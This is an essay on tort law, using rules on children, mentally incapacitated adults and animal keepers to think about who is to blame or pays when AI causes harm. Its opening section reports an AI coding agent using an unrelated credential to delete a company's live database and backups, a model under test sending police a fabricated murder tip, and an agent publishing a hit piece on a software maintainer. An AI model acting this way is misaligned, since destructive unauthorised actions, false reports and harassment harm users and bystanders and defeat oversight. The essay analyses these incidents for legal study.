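# Children, Incapacitated Adults and Animals in Tort Law as a Model for AI Blameworthiness

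## What is being compared, and why does it matter who is blamed?

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue for compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract. Most of its rules assume that the defendant has the understanding of an ordinary adult. But a five-year-old can throw a stone through a window, a man in a psychotic episode can drive into a shop front, and a dog can bite the postman. Judges have long had to decide who pays in such cases. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system can do damage that no person chose. The older rules are an obvious place to look for guidance, but how much they help depends on whether the question is who should pay or who deserves blame.

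On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a program that writes and runs code for users, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a credential problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's setup required no confirmation. The storage turned out to hold the live database, and the backups stored nearby were deleted too. All this took nine seconds. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could find no record of customers who had come to collect a car. Railway later restored the data.

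Nobody had asked for a deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the key was meant for routine work, and eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* adds that the company did not realise the key could reach live data. So no one foresaw this particular deletion. But Crane himself pointed to earlier reports of Cursor ignoring users' rules and changing files it was not supposed to touch, so the general danger was foreseeable.

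Suppose the data had stayed lost. Who should take the blame, who should answer for what happened, and who should pay? The candidates include Anthropic, the makers of Cursor, PocketOS and Railway. Some people would add the agent, which produced something like a confession when Crane asked it for an explanation.

### Blameworthiness, accountability and liability

Those questions can have different answers, and Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, give each its own kind of responsibility.

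Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an act or omission. Lima and Cha take five necessary conditions for it from earlier philosophical work: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. In plainer terms, the person must be capable of grasping moral reasons and acting on them, must have caused the harm, must have known enough about what they were doing, must have been free to do otherwise, and must have done something wrong. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets the causal condition when the car hits someone, but not the conditions of knowledge or wrongdoing. On freedom, Lima and Cha count everyone as free except people who are under age or mentally impaired, so their account already sets apart two of the groups that tort lawyers treat specially. (Whether an AI system could meet the five conditions is a separate and disputed matter.)

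Accountability belongs to whoever had the task of bringing something about or preventing it. It requires the capacity to act responsibly and a causal connection to what happened, but not knowledge. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. This criticism is about accountability because Anthropic was running the test and had to answer for how it went, whether or not any engineer deserved blame for the tip or anybody lost money by it.

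Liability is the legal duty to compensate, which can exist without moral agency or blame. Lima and Cha give the example of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, in Arizona in 2018. They describe the safety operator in the car as the main person to blame, while Uber, which owned the car and had helped make it, bore the cost.

Writers in this field do not all use these terms the same way. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) works from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It calls the duties of a job "role-responsibility" and reserves "accountability" for being open to moral sanction. This sense of accountability is closer to what Lima and Cha mean by blameworthiness.

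### Some tort law

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. A cyclist whom a car knocks down can sue the driver, although the two had never met, let alone signed anything. PocketOS had contracts with its suppliers and its customers, so much of its own quarrel would turn on their terms. The traveller at the rental counter had presumably never dealt with Anthropic or Railway, and tort matters most to people in that position. (The traveller's claim would be weak all the same, because courts are slow to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A broken leg would be different.)

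Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and thereby causing foreseeable harm. An example is a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor for an hour, causing a customer to slip. Porter and colleagues describe the standard as that of a reasonable person carrying out the same function, so a court would compare a software engineer with other software engineers.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent. If a zoo's lion gets out and mauls a passer-by, the zoo pays however good its fences were. The victim must still prove that the lion did the harm, and the zoo may have some defences.

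Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. A bakery pays when its driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian while making deliveries, even if the bakery chose and trained the driver well. The rule applies only if the driver committed a wrong, so it is awkward to apply to a machine that may be incapable of committing one.

Product liability covers harm from defective goods. If a new kettle with bad wiring shocks its owner, the manufacturer pays. In many legal systems the owner does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, although American courts often judge a product's design and warnings by a test close to negligence.

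Fault matters in negligence because if everybody took reasonable care, the claim fails and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, a defendant can have to pay without being at fault. Even in negligence, though, being at fault is not quite the same as being blameworthy. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, so a learner who does her best and still hits a lamp post can be negligent and have to pay, even though few people would think badly of her.

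Blame also matters when compensation is not in dispute. Porter and colleagues note that tracing responsibility after an accident helps engineers and policymakers prevent the next one. Blaming people for what they could not control is also unjust, and this concern underlies the best-known philosophical argument about AI and responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

The argument concerns self-learning AI, meaning a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules its programmers wrote. The three stakeholders are the developer who builds the system, the deployer who puts it into use and the user who instructs it. When a hospital buys a diagnostic program from a software company, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor who consults the program is the user. These roles often overlap. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model and the makers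 of Cursor developed the agent around it, while PocketOS was both deployer and user. Railway, whose setup allowed the deletion, had none of these roles.

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual, whether written or implicit, determines who has control. Someone who burns down the house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

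Learning machines upset this arrangement to different degrees. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores its information in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to test it to find out what it does. If the system keeps learning by trial and error after delivery, mistakes become part of how it works, and earlier tests may no longer show how it behaves. An agent also operates out of its maker's sight. Matthias imagined a self-adjusting elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting, and a robot pet that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, then runs into a small child. He argued that in such cases no human has enough control over the machine's action to be justly held responsible for it.

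That is half of the gap as people now usually describe it. The other half is that the machine cannot be blamed either. Matthias did not argue for this, and wrote that the gap concerned the human side of the relationship. Lima and Cha state the missing premise, that an AI is not a moral agent and does not understand its actions. Together, the two halves imply that there can be harm for which nobody meets the conditions of blame.

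The size of the gap depends on whether the responsibility in question is moral or legal. Matthias deliberately treated the two together, but his argument is much stronger for moral responsibility. A manufacturer that could not have known what its elevator would do may be morally innocent and still be liable, because strict liability does not require fault. He also conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. In another footnote, he set aside statistical knowledge. Knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best does not guarantee against an error, so in his view it does not settle who is responsible. But negligence does not require that kind of certainty, and a shopkeeper who leaves a floor wet is negligent even without knowing which customer will fall, or when.

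Some critics go further and argue that a person at fault can usually be found. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, uses the PocketOS case to argue that responsibility should follow the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. There, someone left a powerful key in a file where the agent could find it, and nobody had checked what the key could do. Railway allowed a destructive command to run without confirmation and kept backups where the same command would erase them. If Crane is right, Cursor's makers had a history of similar complaints.

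The reply also applies to an incident that looks more like a true gap. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a long attack on a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator, quoted in the volunteer's account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The volunteer estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had posed as a machine. Even in the scenario he thought most likely, the operator had been telling the agent to answer people without asking first, and left it running for six days after the attack appeared.

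However, it is easier to find a fault than to find one proportionate to the harm. Leaving a key in the wrong file is a common lapse, and being to blame for it is not the same as being to blame for destroying a customer's records. When several companies each contribute a small lapse, the result is what Porter and colleagues, following earlier writers, call the problem of many hands, in which so many people influenced the outcome that it is hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. The word "usually" also allows for cases in which everyone took reasonable care and harm still occurred. The gap in blame looks narrower than Matthias thought, but the reply does not eliminate it.

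### Children, incapacitated adults and animals

Young children, adults with severe mental incapacity and animals seem relevant because they act on their own, cause harm and lack full capacity. Unlike a hammer, a toddler or a dog moves without anyone setting it in motion, and the parent or keeper only partly controls where it goes. Such actors lack what Hart called "capacity-responsibility", meaning powers such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. Porter and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they assume that the people in it have these powers, but tort lawyers have had to deal with cases where that assumption is false.

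People also learn in similar ways what these actors will do. Matthias remarked that nobody can look inside another creature's head, so people judge humans and animals by watching and testing them. An engineer learns how a neural network behaves in much the same way as a keeper learns a dog's temper.

"Limited-capacity actor" is a safer term for the child, the incapacitated adult and the animal than "responsible nonhuman agent", which is sometimes used but fits none of them. Children and incapacitated adults are human, and courts sometimes hold them liable in their own right. Animals are not human, but modern tort law does not hold them responsible for anything. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have none. When a car or a pet dog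 does harm, either responsibility traces back to a subject, such as the manufacturer or the owner, or the event counts as an act of God. (Medieval Europeans sometimes treated a harmful animal or object as a subject because they believed an evil spirit was in it.) AI systems are currently objects too, wherever the law has addressed the question. The closest thing the law has to a responsible nonhuman agent is the business corporation, which acts through people.

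The comparison can be used to support two claims, which need different evidence. One is that AI companies should be liable for harm their systems cause, as keepers are for harm their animals cause. The case for this can rest on who controls the risk, who profits from it and who can insure against it, without showing that either the system or the company was at fault. The other claim is that an AI system is itself partly to blame, as an older child might be. That depends on what the system understands and whether it acts freely, which rules about who pays for damage cannot establish.

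Some of the rules, however, depend on what a keeper knew about an animal, or on what a child of a given age could be expected to understand. These conditions are similar to the knowledge and capacity that blame requires, so a lesson about blameworthiness might come from these rules more than from strict liability.

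## When does the law hold children and mentally incapacitated adults liable?

In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, judges hold children to a lower standard than adults, but they mostly hold adults with dementia or schizophrenia to the same standard as other adults. German law treats the two groups much more alike.

### Children

American courts often take their rules from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of case law revised every few decades by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It has no force in a state until that state's courts adopt it. Under section 10 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, children are negligent if they take less care than a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience. Children under five cannot be negligent. The special standard does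 not apply to older children engaged in a dangerous activity that is characteristic of adults.

Justice Petersen (2021), in *Donovan v. Sutton*, applied the child standard to a nine-year-old beginner on a ski slope in Park City, Utah. The girl was skiing at about five miles an hour in a wedge, the position beginners learn for slowing down, when she lost control, straightened out and hit a woman who had stopped to take a photograph. The Utah Supreme Court compared her with other nine-year-olds of similar experience, but did not consider her intelligence because the record contained no evidence of it. The claim against the girl failed because the injured woman could point to nothing careless apart from the loss of control itself.

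One reason to expect less care from children is that childhood is an unavoidable stage of life. In *The Standard of Care Required of Children*, Harry Shulman argued that demanding adult care of children would ignore the facts of life and unduly burden their growth to adulthood. Children learn skills such as cycling partly by making mistakes. Shulman added that some minors are just as competent as adults in some situations, and that the law should then hold them to the adult standard.

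The floor at age five has a different justification. In *Nielsen v. Bell*, a 2016 Utah case (FindLaw), a boy aged four years and nine months threw a rubber toy dolphin at his babysitter. It hit her in an eye that had a transplanted cornea, and she lost all vision in that eye. She conceded that she had no evidence that his parents were negligent, and the court held that the boy could not be negligent, so she was left without a claim.

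The court's reasons concerned blame as well as money. Children under five have a limited understanding of how their actions can hurt people, and little control over their impulses. Following the Restatement's commentary, the judges thought such a child was unlikely to deserve moral criticism or be deterred by tort law. They also worried that the trial might take place years later, when the child could hardly recall what he or she had understood at four, and they thought it unseemly to put so young a child through a lawsuit.

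A dissenting judge agreed that there should be some cutoff but complained that the majority had relied on old cases in which judges guessed at what children can do. The judge said that, according to cognitive psychology, planning and impulse control begin to develop at about three and most children have acquired them by eight. The judge would have exempted children under three and presumed that those aged three to seven lack the capacity for negligence, but would have let the claimant rebut that presumption with expert evidence. The majority accepted that some four-year-olds are more mature than some five-year-olds, but preferred a fixed line because it thought cases in which a child under five ought to be liable would be too rare to justify examining each child's mind.

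Other states set the cutoff at four, six or seven, and a few have no fixed cutoff. About a dozen follow the "Illinois rule", under which children below seven are incapable of negligence, those between seven and fourteen are presumed incapable, and those fourteen and over are presumed capable. North Carolina has a separate model jury instruction for the middle group, the UNC School of Government's *Negligence of Minor Between Seven and 14 Years of Age* (2018). Jurors there allow for the child's age both when they assess how careful the child was and when they assess whether such a child could have foreseen an injury.

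Driving is the standard example of an adult activity. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1605. Ordinary care of minor*, jurors judge a minor by the care of a reasonably careful minor of the same age, mental capacity and experience. Judges do not give this instruction if they find that the minor took on an adult's responsibility by driving or doing something similar. The usual argument for this exception is that other people on the road cannot see that a driver is fourteen, and so cannot keep clear, whereas anyone can see a small child coming down a beginners' slope. The law stops making allowances for the fourteen-year-old because driving puts others in more danger, even though the child's judgment is no better behind the wheel.

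England has no minimum age for liability in tort. In the leading case, described in Andrew Mitchell's *Mullin v Richards (1998)*, two fifteen-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one snapped and a piece blinded Teresa Mullin in her right eye. The trial judge found both girls negligent and awarded Mullin half her damages. According to Casemine's *Mullin v. Richards & Anor*, the Court of Appeal reversed this because the judge should have asked what a reasonable fifteen-year-old would have foreseen. Ruler fights were common at the school, nobody had banned them or warned against them, and there was no history of injuries.

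Lord Justice Waller (2009) went a little further in *Orchard v Lee*, where a thirteen-year-old playing tag had run backwards into a lunchtime supervisor and injured her quite seriously. For Waller, the main question was whether the boy's conduct was culpable, meaning that it fell below what should be expected of a child his age. He said a child must be careless "to a very high degree" to be culpable. He thought it too broad to ask only whether the boy could foresee an injury, since any thirteen-year-old knows that tag leads to bumps and bruises. The boy was not liable because he had been playing an ordinary game in a permitted place.

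Waller relied on *McHale v Watson*, an Australian case in which a twelve-year-old boy threw a piece of sharpened metal at a post and it glanced off and hit a girl in the eye. Justice Kitto, one of the majority who found for the boy, said the standard was objective and based on an ordinary child of comparable age. The American test is more personal because it also considers the particular child's intelligence and experience. A Utah court might therefore make allowance for a twelve-year-old's unusually poor understanding where an English court would not.

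Section 828 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* sets age limits for liability. A child under seven is not responsible for damage. Children from seven to nine are not responsible for harm they cause in an accident with a motor vehicle, a railway or a suspension railway, unless they meant to cause it. In all other cases, minors from seven to seventeen are not responsible if they lacked the insight needed to recognise their responsibility. The German rule is therefore more lenient in traffic, while the American rule is stricter, because the German rule is meant for small children who step into the road and the American rule for teenagers who drive.

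Section 829, which German lawyers call the "millionaires' paragraph", limits this protection. A child who is not responsible must still pay compensation so far as fairness requires it, given the circumstances of both sides. This applies only if the victim cannot get the money from a supervisor, and the child must keep enough to live on. For example, if a six-year-old with a large inheritance injures a neighbour who has almost nothing, the child may have to pay, even though a six-year-old is not responsible under the preceding section.

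### Parents

In common-law countries, parents are liable for their own carelessness, usually as negligent supervision, but not automatically for what their children do. Section 316 of the second Restatement, which Petersen quotes, requires a parent to take reasonable care to stop a minor child from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm to them. The duty applies only if the parent knows or has reason to know that they can control the child, and knows or should know of the need and opportunity to do so.

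The Restatement deliberately distinguishes "has reason to know" from "should know." Someone has reason to know a fact if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it, and should know it if a reasonable person in their place would have found it out. A parent who never noticed that a child needed controlling may therefore still be liable if an attentive parent would have noticed.

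The need for control often depends on the child's propensity, or tendency to cause a certain kind of harm. A mother who knows that her son has been firing an air rifle at passers-by has good reason to lock it away. If she knows only that he is rude and skips school, she has no particular reason to expect a shooting. Courts commonly look for similar earlier conduct. A keeper's knowledge of an animal matters in a comparable way. Very young children are different, because a toddler near a busy road needs watching regardless of past conduct.

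The skier's father shows what reasonable supervision can look like. He chose a beginners' run and skied backwards to watch his daughter, who had taken lessons the year before. The injured woman argued that he knew the girl was inexperienced, frightened and probably tired, and that he should have grabbed her or shouted a warning. The trial judge saw no duty to grab her and doubted that he had time. The Utah Supreme Court did not decide whether to adopt section 316, because the woman had not shown that the father would be liable under it. She lost against both the child and the parent, although none of the three had clearly done anything wrong.

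Under section 832 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, the parents have to prove their innocence. Anyone whom the law obliges to supervise a minor must compensate for damage the minor unlawfully causes, unless the supervisor shows that the supervision was adequate or that adequate supervision would have made no difference. If a German four-year-old hits a visitor with a toy and nobody can establish what the parents were doing, the parents pay. In Utah the same lack of evidence ended the babysitter's claim against the parents. (A German babysitter might have had a problem of her own, because section 832 also covers people who take on supervision by contract.)

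The Code also settles whether the parent or the child ultimately bears the loss. If a careless father and his sixteen-year-old are both responsible, the victim can claim the full sum from either of them, but section 840 places the whole burden on the sixteen-year-old in the end. If the child is liable only on grounds of fairness under section 829, the supervising parent bears the whole loss instead. The child's capacity can therefore determine who finally pays, even where the parent made the same mistake in both cases.

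France goes furthest in holding parents liable. Under article 1242 of its Civil Code, parents who exercise parental authority are liable for damage their minor children cause, and since the *Bertrand* decision of 1997, good supervision has not been a defence. Their defences are *force majeure* (roughly, an outside event that nobody could foresee or resist) and the victim's own fault. In *Levert* (2001), France's highest civil court held that parents are liable even if the child was not at fault. A French court would probably have made the father in the Utah skiing accident pay, without implying any criticism of him or his daughter.

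Most American states have adopted a limited version of this approach by statute. These laws make parents pay without proof that they were careless, but usually only for wilful or malicious acts, and often only up to a fixed amount. Section 1714.1 of California's Civil Code, for example, covers a minor's wilful misconduct, with a base limit of $25,000 per wrong that rises with the cost of living. That would cover a smashed shop window but not the loss of an eye. The statute would not have helped the woman on the ski slope, because the girl did not run into her on purpose.

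### Mentally incapacitated adults

Under section 11(c) of the third Restatement, courts ignore an adult's mental or emotional disability when they decide whether the adult was negligent, but they do consider physical disability. A blind man has to take the care of a reasonably careful blind man, and a driver who has a sudden, unforeseeable seizure is not negligent. In *Gioia v. Ratner* (2016), a Massachusetts Superior Court case, the defence tried to extend the seizure rule to a man who had been delirious. The judge answered that a different rule applies to mentally disabled adults, and quoted section 11(c).

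The court took the same approach in the English case *Dunnage v Randall*, described in the UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015). A man with paranoid schizophrenia came to his nephew's home during a severe episode and fetched a petrol can and a lighter from his car. The nephew tried to drag him clear, but the uncle lit the petrol. The uncle died, and the nephew suffered serious burns. Psychiatrists for both sides agreed that the uncle was too deluded to control his actions or form a rational intention.

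The trial judge dismissed the nephew's claim because the uncle had lacked volition, but the Court of Appeal allowed it. Lord Justice Vos reasoned that a person who acts irrationally is still acting, and that courts should not adjust the standard of care to a defendant's personal characteristics unless the defendant is a child. Lady Justice Arden conceded that in a hard case the defendant may not know how to avoid injuring people. She described liability as a condition of being able to move freely in society despite the illness.

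The nephew was in practice suing his uncle's household insurers, whose policy covered accidental injuries but not wilful or malicious ones. Arden held that the injury was accidental because the uncle had lost control of his ability to make choices and so could not have intended it. The court therefore found both that he was negligent and that he could not choose what he did. On Lima and Cha's account, which makes freedom a condition of blame, he was liable but not blameworthy.

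American courts openly acknowledge that they hold mentally disabled adults to the ordinary standard of care for reasons of policy, not fault. In *Carol Creasy v. Lloyd Rusk*, Justice Sullivan (2000) quoted a Florida court's view that no idea of fault can apply to someone who cannot control their actions through reason, and listed the five policy reasons that courts cite most often. First, if one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it. Second, liability gives relatives and others with an interest in the person's estate a reason to prevent harm. Third, nobody will gain by faking an illness. Fourth, courts will not have to measure mental disability or separate it from ordinary differences in temperament and intelligence. Fifth, people who live in the world should pay for the damage they do there, since it is better for their assets to go to the victim than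 to stay with them.

Sullivan suspected that the last of these came from a time when people thought the mentally ill belonged in institutions, so liability was a condition of letting them out. Since the 1970s American legislatures have favoured treatment in the community. Sullivan argued that this policy also supports liability, because people with disabilities should be treated like everyone else, though he noted the irony of opposite policies leading to the same rule.

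Critics can object that the rule is unfair to people who cannot meet the standard however hard they try. In *Mochen v. State* (1974), the New York Appellate Division gave a possible answer: negligence never depended on the defendant's subjective fault. A clumsy man or a learner driver may also fall short while trying his best, and his victim is hurt just as badly as the victim of someone who is ill.

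This is true of clumsiness, but it does not explain why the same courts make allowances for blindness, seizures and childhood. If the standard ignored the defendant's capacities altogether, courts could not make those allowances. The case for ignoring mental disability therefore depends on policy reasons. Jean Eggen (2024), in *Mental Disabilities and Duty in Negligence Law*, argues that these reasons no longer hold and that neuroscience may help reform the law. Better science could ease the worries about faking and measurement. It would do less to weaken the argument that the person who caused the loss should bear it, because the premise of that argument is already that the defendant is innocent.

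Some courts have made an exception for sudden illness. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance*, Chief Justice Hallows (1970) considered the case of Erma Veith, a Wisconsin driver who believed that God had taken hold of her steering wheel. When she saw a truck ahead, she accelerated to take off, believing she could fly because Batman could. Hallows held that a driver is not negligent if a mental disorder strikes without warning and leaves the driver unable to understand the duty to drive carefully or unable to control the car. He saw no reason to treat such a disorder differently from a heart attack, and thought it unjust to hold people responsible for conduct they could not avoid because of an incapacity they had not known about beforehand.

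Veith's insurer lost anyway. She had been having religious visions for some time before the crash and had told her daughter about them, so the jury inferred that she had some warning. The court let the verdict stand, although the psychiatrist had testified that she had none and two jurors agreed with him. On this view Veith was at fault for driving at all, much as an epileptic who knows that a seizure is likely is negligent to drive. But the comparison is strained, because an epileptic can recognise the condition as an illness. Veith thought that her visions were real, so her disorder kept her from seeing the danger it created.

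The law treats professional caregivers differently from other victims. Carol Creasy, the claimant in the Indiana case, was a nursing assistant helping to put Lloyd Rusk to bed. Rusk had advanced Alzheimer's disease. While a colleague held his wrists to stop him hitting them, he kicked Creasy several times in the knee and hip, and she injured her back. Sullivan held that adults with mental disabilities generally owe the ordinary duty of care, but that Rusk did not owe it to Creasy.

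Sullivan reached this result by reviewing the policy reasons for liability. Creasy knew that Rusk was violent, had noticed his agitation that evening and could have asked for more help. Rusk's wife had already put him in a nursing home, so liability was not needed to encourage her to restrain him. Nobody would fake dementia and move into a home to avoid being sued. Rusk's illness was the reason Creasy had a job there, and the home was a paid business that could take precautions. Indiana also has a workers' compensation scheme for injuries at work. Sullivan compared Creasy to a firefighter, who generally cannot sue over the dangers the job involves.

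Courts in Wisconsin, Florida and California, and a federal court in Connecticut, had reached similar results. Rusk's incapacity was necessary for this exception but not sufficient. If he had wandered into the street and knocked over a pedestrian, the reasons for the ordinary rule would have been much stronger, even though his understanding would have been no better. The two cases differ in what the victim knew and in who could best guard against the risk.

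German law starts from the opposite rule. Under section 827 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a person is not responsible for damage done while unconscious or in a state of pathological mental disturbance that rules out the free exercise of will. But if people bring on such a state temporarily with alcohol or similar means, the law treats them as negligent unless they got into it without fault, for example because a stranger spiked their drink. As in Veith's case, liability depends on what the person did earlier, when they still had a choice.

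On the psychiatrists' evidence, the uncle in *Dunnage* would probably not have been responsible in Germany. The victim of such a person can claim in two other ways. Section 832 applies to people who must supervise an adult because of a mental or physical condition, just as it applies to parents, and section 829 allows a claim against the incapacitated person on grounds of fairness.

### Why the rules for children and adults differ

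The law does not follow a general principle that less capacity means less liability, though such a principle would be convenient, especially for comparisons with AI. Indiana once had a similar rule. Before *Creasy* reached the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals had held that a person's mental capacity always matters to the duty of care, whether that person is a child or an adult. Sullivan agreed that this accurately stated Indiana law, but changed the law. Indiana now adjusts the standard of care to a child's capacity, but generally not to an adult's.

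The policy arguments only partly explain why the law is more lenient with young children than with mentally incapacitated adults. A four-year-old who blinds a babysitter is also an innocent person who caused a loss, and making the child pay would also give the parents a reason to be careful. If those arguments were decisive, they would justify holding small children liable too. The difficulty of proof explains the difference better. A birth certificate settles a child's age, and nobody can pretend to be four, but to adjust the standard for an adult, a court would have to assess that adult's mind. Childhood is also temporary and universal, so most people who bear a loss because of the child standard have benefited from it themselves.

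None of these differences makes the adult more to blame than the child. A delusional man may understand what he is doing less well than a bright ten-year-old does, yet an English or American court would usually hold him to the higher standard of a reasonable adult. The ten-year-old would also be held to that standard when driving a car.

German law comes closer to a single principle. It excuses both young children and deluded adults because they lack insight or free will. But section 829 of the Code can still require them to pay compensation.

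## When must the keeper of an animal pay, and what must the keeper know?

A person harmed by an animal sues its keeper, meaning whoever owns or possesses it. Nobody can sue the animal itself, so courts never have to decide how careful it should have been. At common law, whether the keeper must pay depends on the kind of animal and, if it is domesticated, on what the keeper knew about it.

### Wild animals

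In *May v Burdett*, an English case of 1846, a monkey bit a woman, who sued its keeper. She alleged that he knew the monkey was dangerous, but not that he had been careless in securing it. The court held that she did not have to allege carelessness. Someone who keeps an animal that he knows is apt to attack people is liable when it does, because the wrong is keeping it with that knowledge. Later judges stopped requiring proof of the keeper's knowledge for species that are dangerous by nature, on the theory that everyone knows what a bear or a tiger can do.

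The good character of a particular animal makes no difference. In 1957 Mr Justice Devlin decided a claim about a trained circus elephant that chased a small barking dog and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. He thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable anyway because elephants as a species are dangerous.

American law is similar. Section 22 of the third Restatement makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A man who raised a bear from a cub and believes it is gentle is therefore liable if it mauls a visitor.

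### Domesticated animals

The keeper of a dog, a horse or a cow is strictly liable at common law only if he knew that it had a dangerous propensity. Lawyers call this the scienter rule, from a Latin word for "knowingly". The American version, section 23 of the third Restatement, also covers a keeper who had reason to know. The propensity must be abnormal for that category of animal, and the harm must result from it. The rule does not apply if someone trips over a sleeping dog that is known to bite strangers.

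"Reason to know" has the same limited meaning here as for parents. Someone who buys an adult dog and asks nothing about its past may therefore escape strict liability for its first attack, even if a few questions to the seller would have revealed that it bites.

A keeper can be liable for a dog's first bite, so the common saying that every dog gets one free bite is only roughly accurate. English judges decided in the 1860s that a keeper could have the necessary knowledge if his dog habitually rushed at people and tried to bite them, even if it had never bitten anyone. New York courts count growling, snapping and baring teeth as evidence of a vicious propensity, but not ordinary barking. In 2004 the state's highest court rejected the claim of a twelve-year-old boy bitten by a dog whose owners used to shut it in the kitchen because it barked at visitors.

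An earlier bite does not always show that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. If a dog bit a vet who was setting its broken leg, that is weak evidence that it would bite the postman. The propensity the keeper knew about must also be relevant to the harm. In an English case of 1928, the keeper of a horse knew that it bit other horses, but he was not liable when it bit a man.

The scienter rule requires knowledge, one of Lima and Cha's five conditions for blame, but it only partly resembles a rule about fault. A farmer who knows his bull is bad-tempered and keeps it behind a sound fence is strictly liable if it breaks out and gores a walker, although it is hard to say what he did wrong. *May v Burdett* treated keeping the animal as the wrong, but keeping a bull or a guard dog is lawful and often reasonable.

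### Negligence without earlier warning

A victim who cannot prove that the keeper knew of a propensity can usually still sue in negligence. *Animals*, a chapter from an Oxford University Press tort textbook, gives the example of *Draper v Hodder* (1972), in which a pack of terriers bit a neighbour's child. The dogs had no record of attacking people, but their owner was negligent because he had failed to control or train the pack adequately, and an experienced breeder should have known that terriers running loose together can be dangerous.

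The keeper's ignorance is therefore less of an excuse in negligence than under the scienter rule, but the victim has to show what the keeper should have done differently.

New York was an exception from 2006 to 2025. Its highest court mostly barred negligence claims for harm done by domestic animals, so a person bitten by a dog with no known vicious propensity generally got nothing, however careless the owner had been. The court abandoned that position in *Flanders v Goodfellow*, a case about a dog that bit a postal worker.

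New South Wales, South Australia and New Zealand have abolished the scienter rule, so people injured by animals there must rely on negligence and other ordinary torts.

### The Animals Act 1971

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* kept strict liability but replaced the common-law rule on wild animals and the scienter rule. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands and its adults are either likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or likely to make any damage they cause severe. Camels qualify, although people elsewhere have domesticated them for thousands of years.

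The damage does not have to be the kind that makes the species dangerous. According to Oxford University Press, the keeper of an elephant is liable if it slips and falls on something, and the owner of a cobra is liable if its sudden appearance makes someone mentally ill.

Dogs, horses, cattle and other animals that do not belong to a dangerous species come under section 2(2). Their keeper is strictly liable if the victim proves three things:

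- (a) The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or any damage of that kind was likely to be severe.
- (b) This was due to characteristics that are not normal in the species, or that are normal in it only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics.

Courts read "likely" in condition (a) as "reasonably to be expected". A well-behaved horse rarely hurts anyone, but if a half-tonne horse hits a car at speed, severe injury is to be expected. The second half of the condition is therefore easier to satisfy than the first.

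Condition (b) covers two sorts of animal. One is an animal that is unusual for its species, such as a nervous horse that injured a groom who was leading it into a trailer. The other is an animal that becomes dangerous only in certain situations. Reviewing earlier cases in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), Lady Justice Hale mentioned a bull mastiff that attacked a child in the street while defending what it took to be its territory. The dog's owners were liable even though other bull mastiffs would have done the same.

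Condition (c) requires actual knowledge. A keeper also counts as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew, and the head of a household counts as knowing what was known to a child under sixteen who lives there and is also a keeper. The keeper only has to know that the species has the characteristic, not that the particular animal does, as Judge Melissa Clarke confirmed in the High Court's *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022). Oxford University Press describes a case in which a keeper had to pay for injuries caused when a horse reared for the first time, because horses in general sometimes rear.

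This can also work in the keeper's favour. A farmer was not liable when a cow became violently disturbed after being separated from her calf. There was no evidence that cows in general become so agitated at weaning, so he could not have known of such a characteristic.

An animal can have more than one keeper. The owner remains a keeper while someone else possesses the animal, and both may be liable. An owner who loses or abandons a dog stays its keeper until somebody else becomes one. If a child under sixteen owns a dog, the head of the household is also its keeper, which stops parents from avoiding liability by putting the dog in a child's name.

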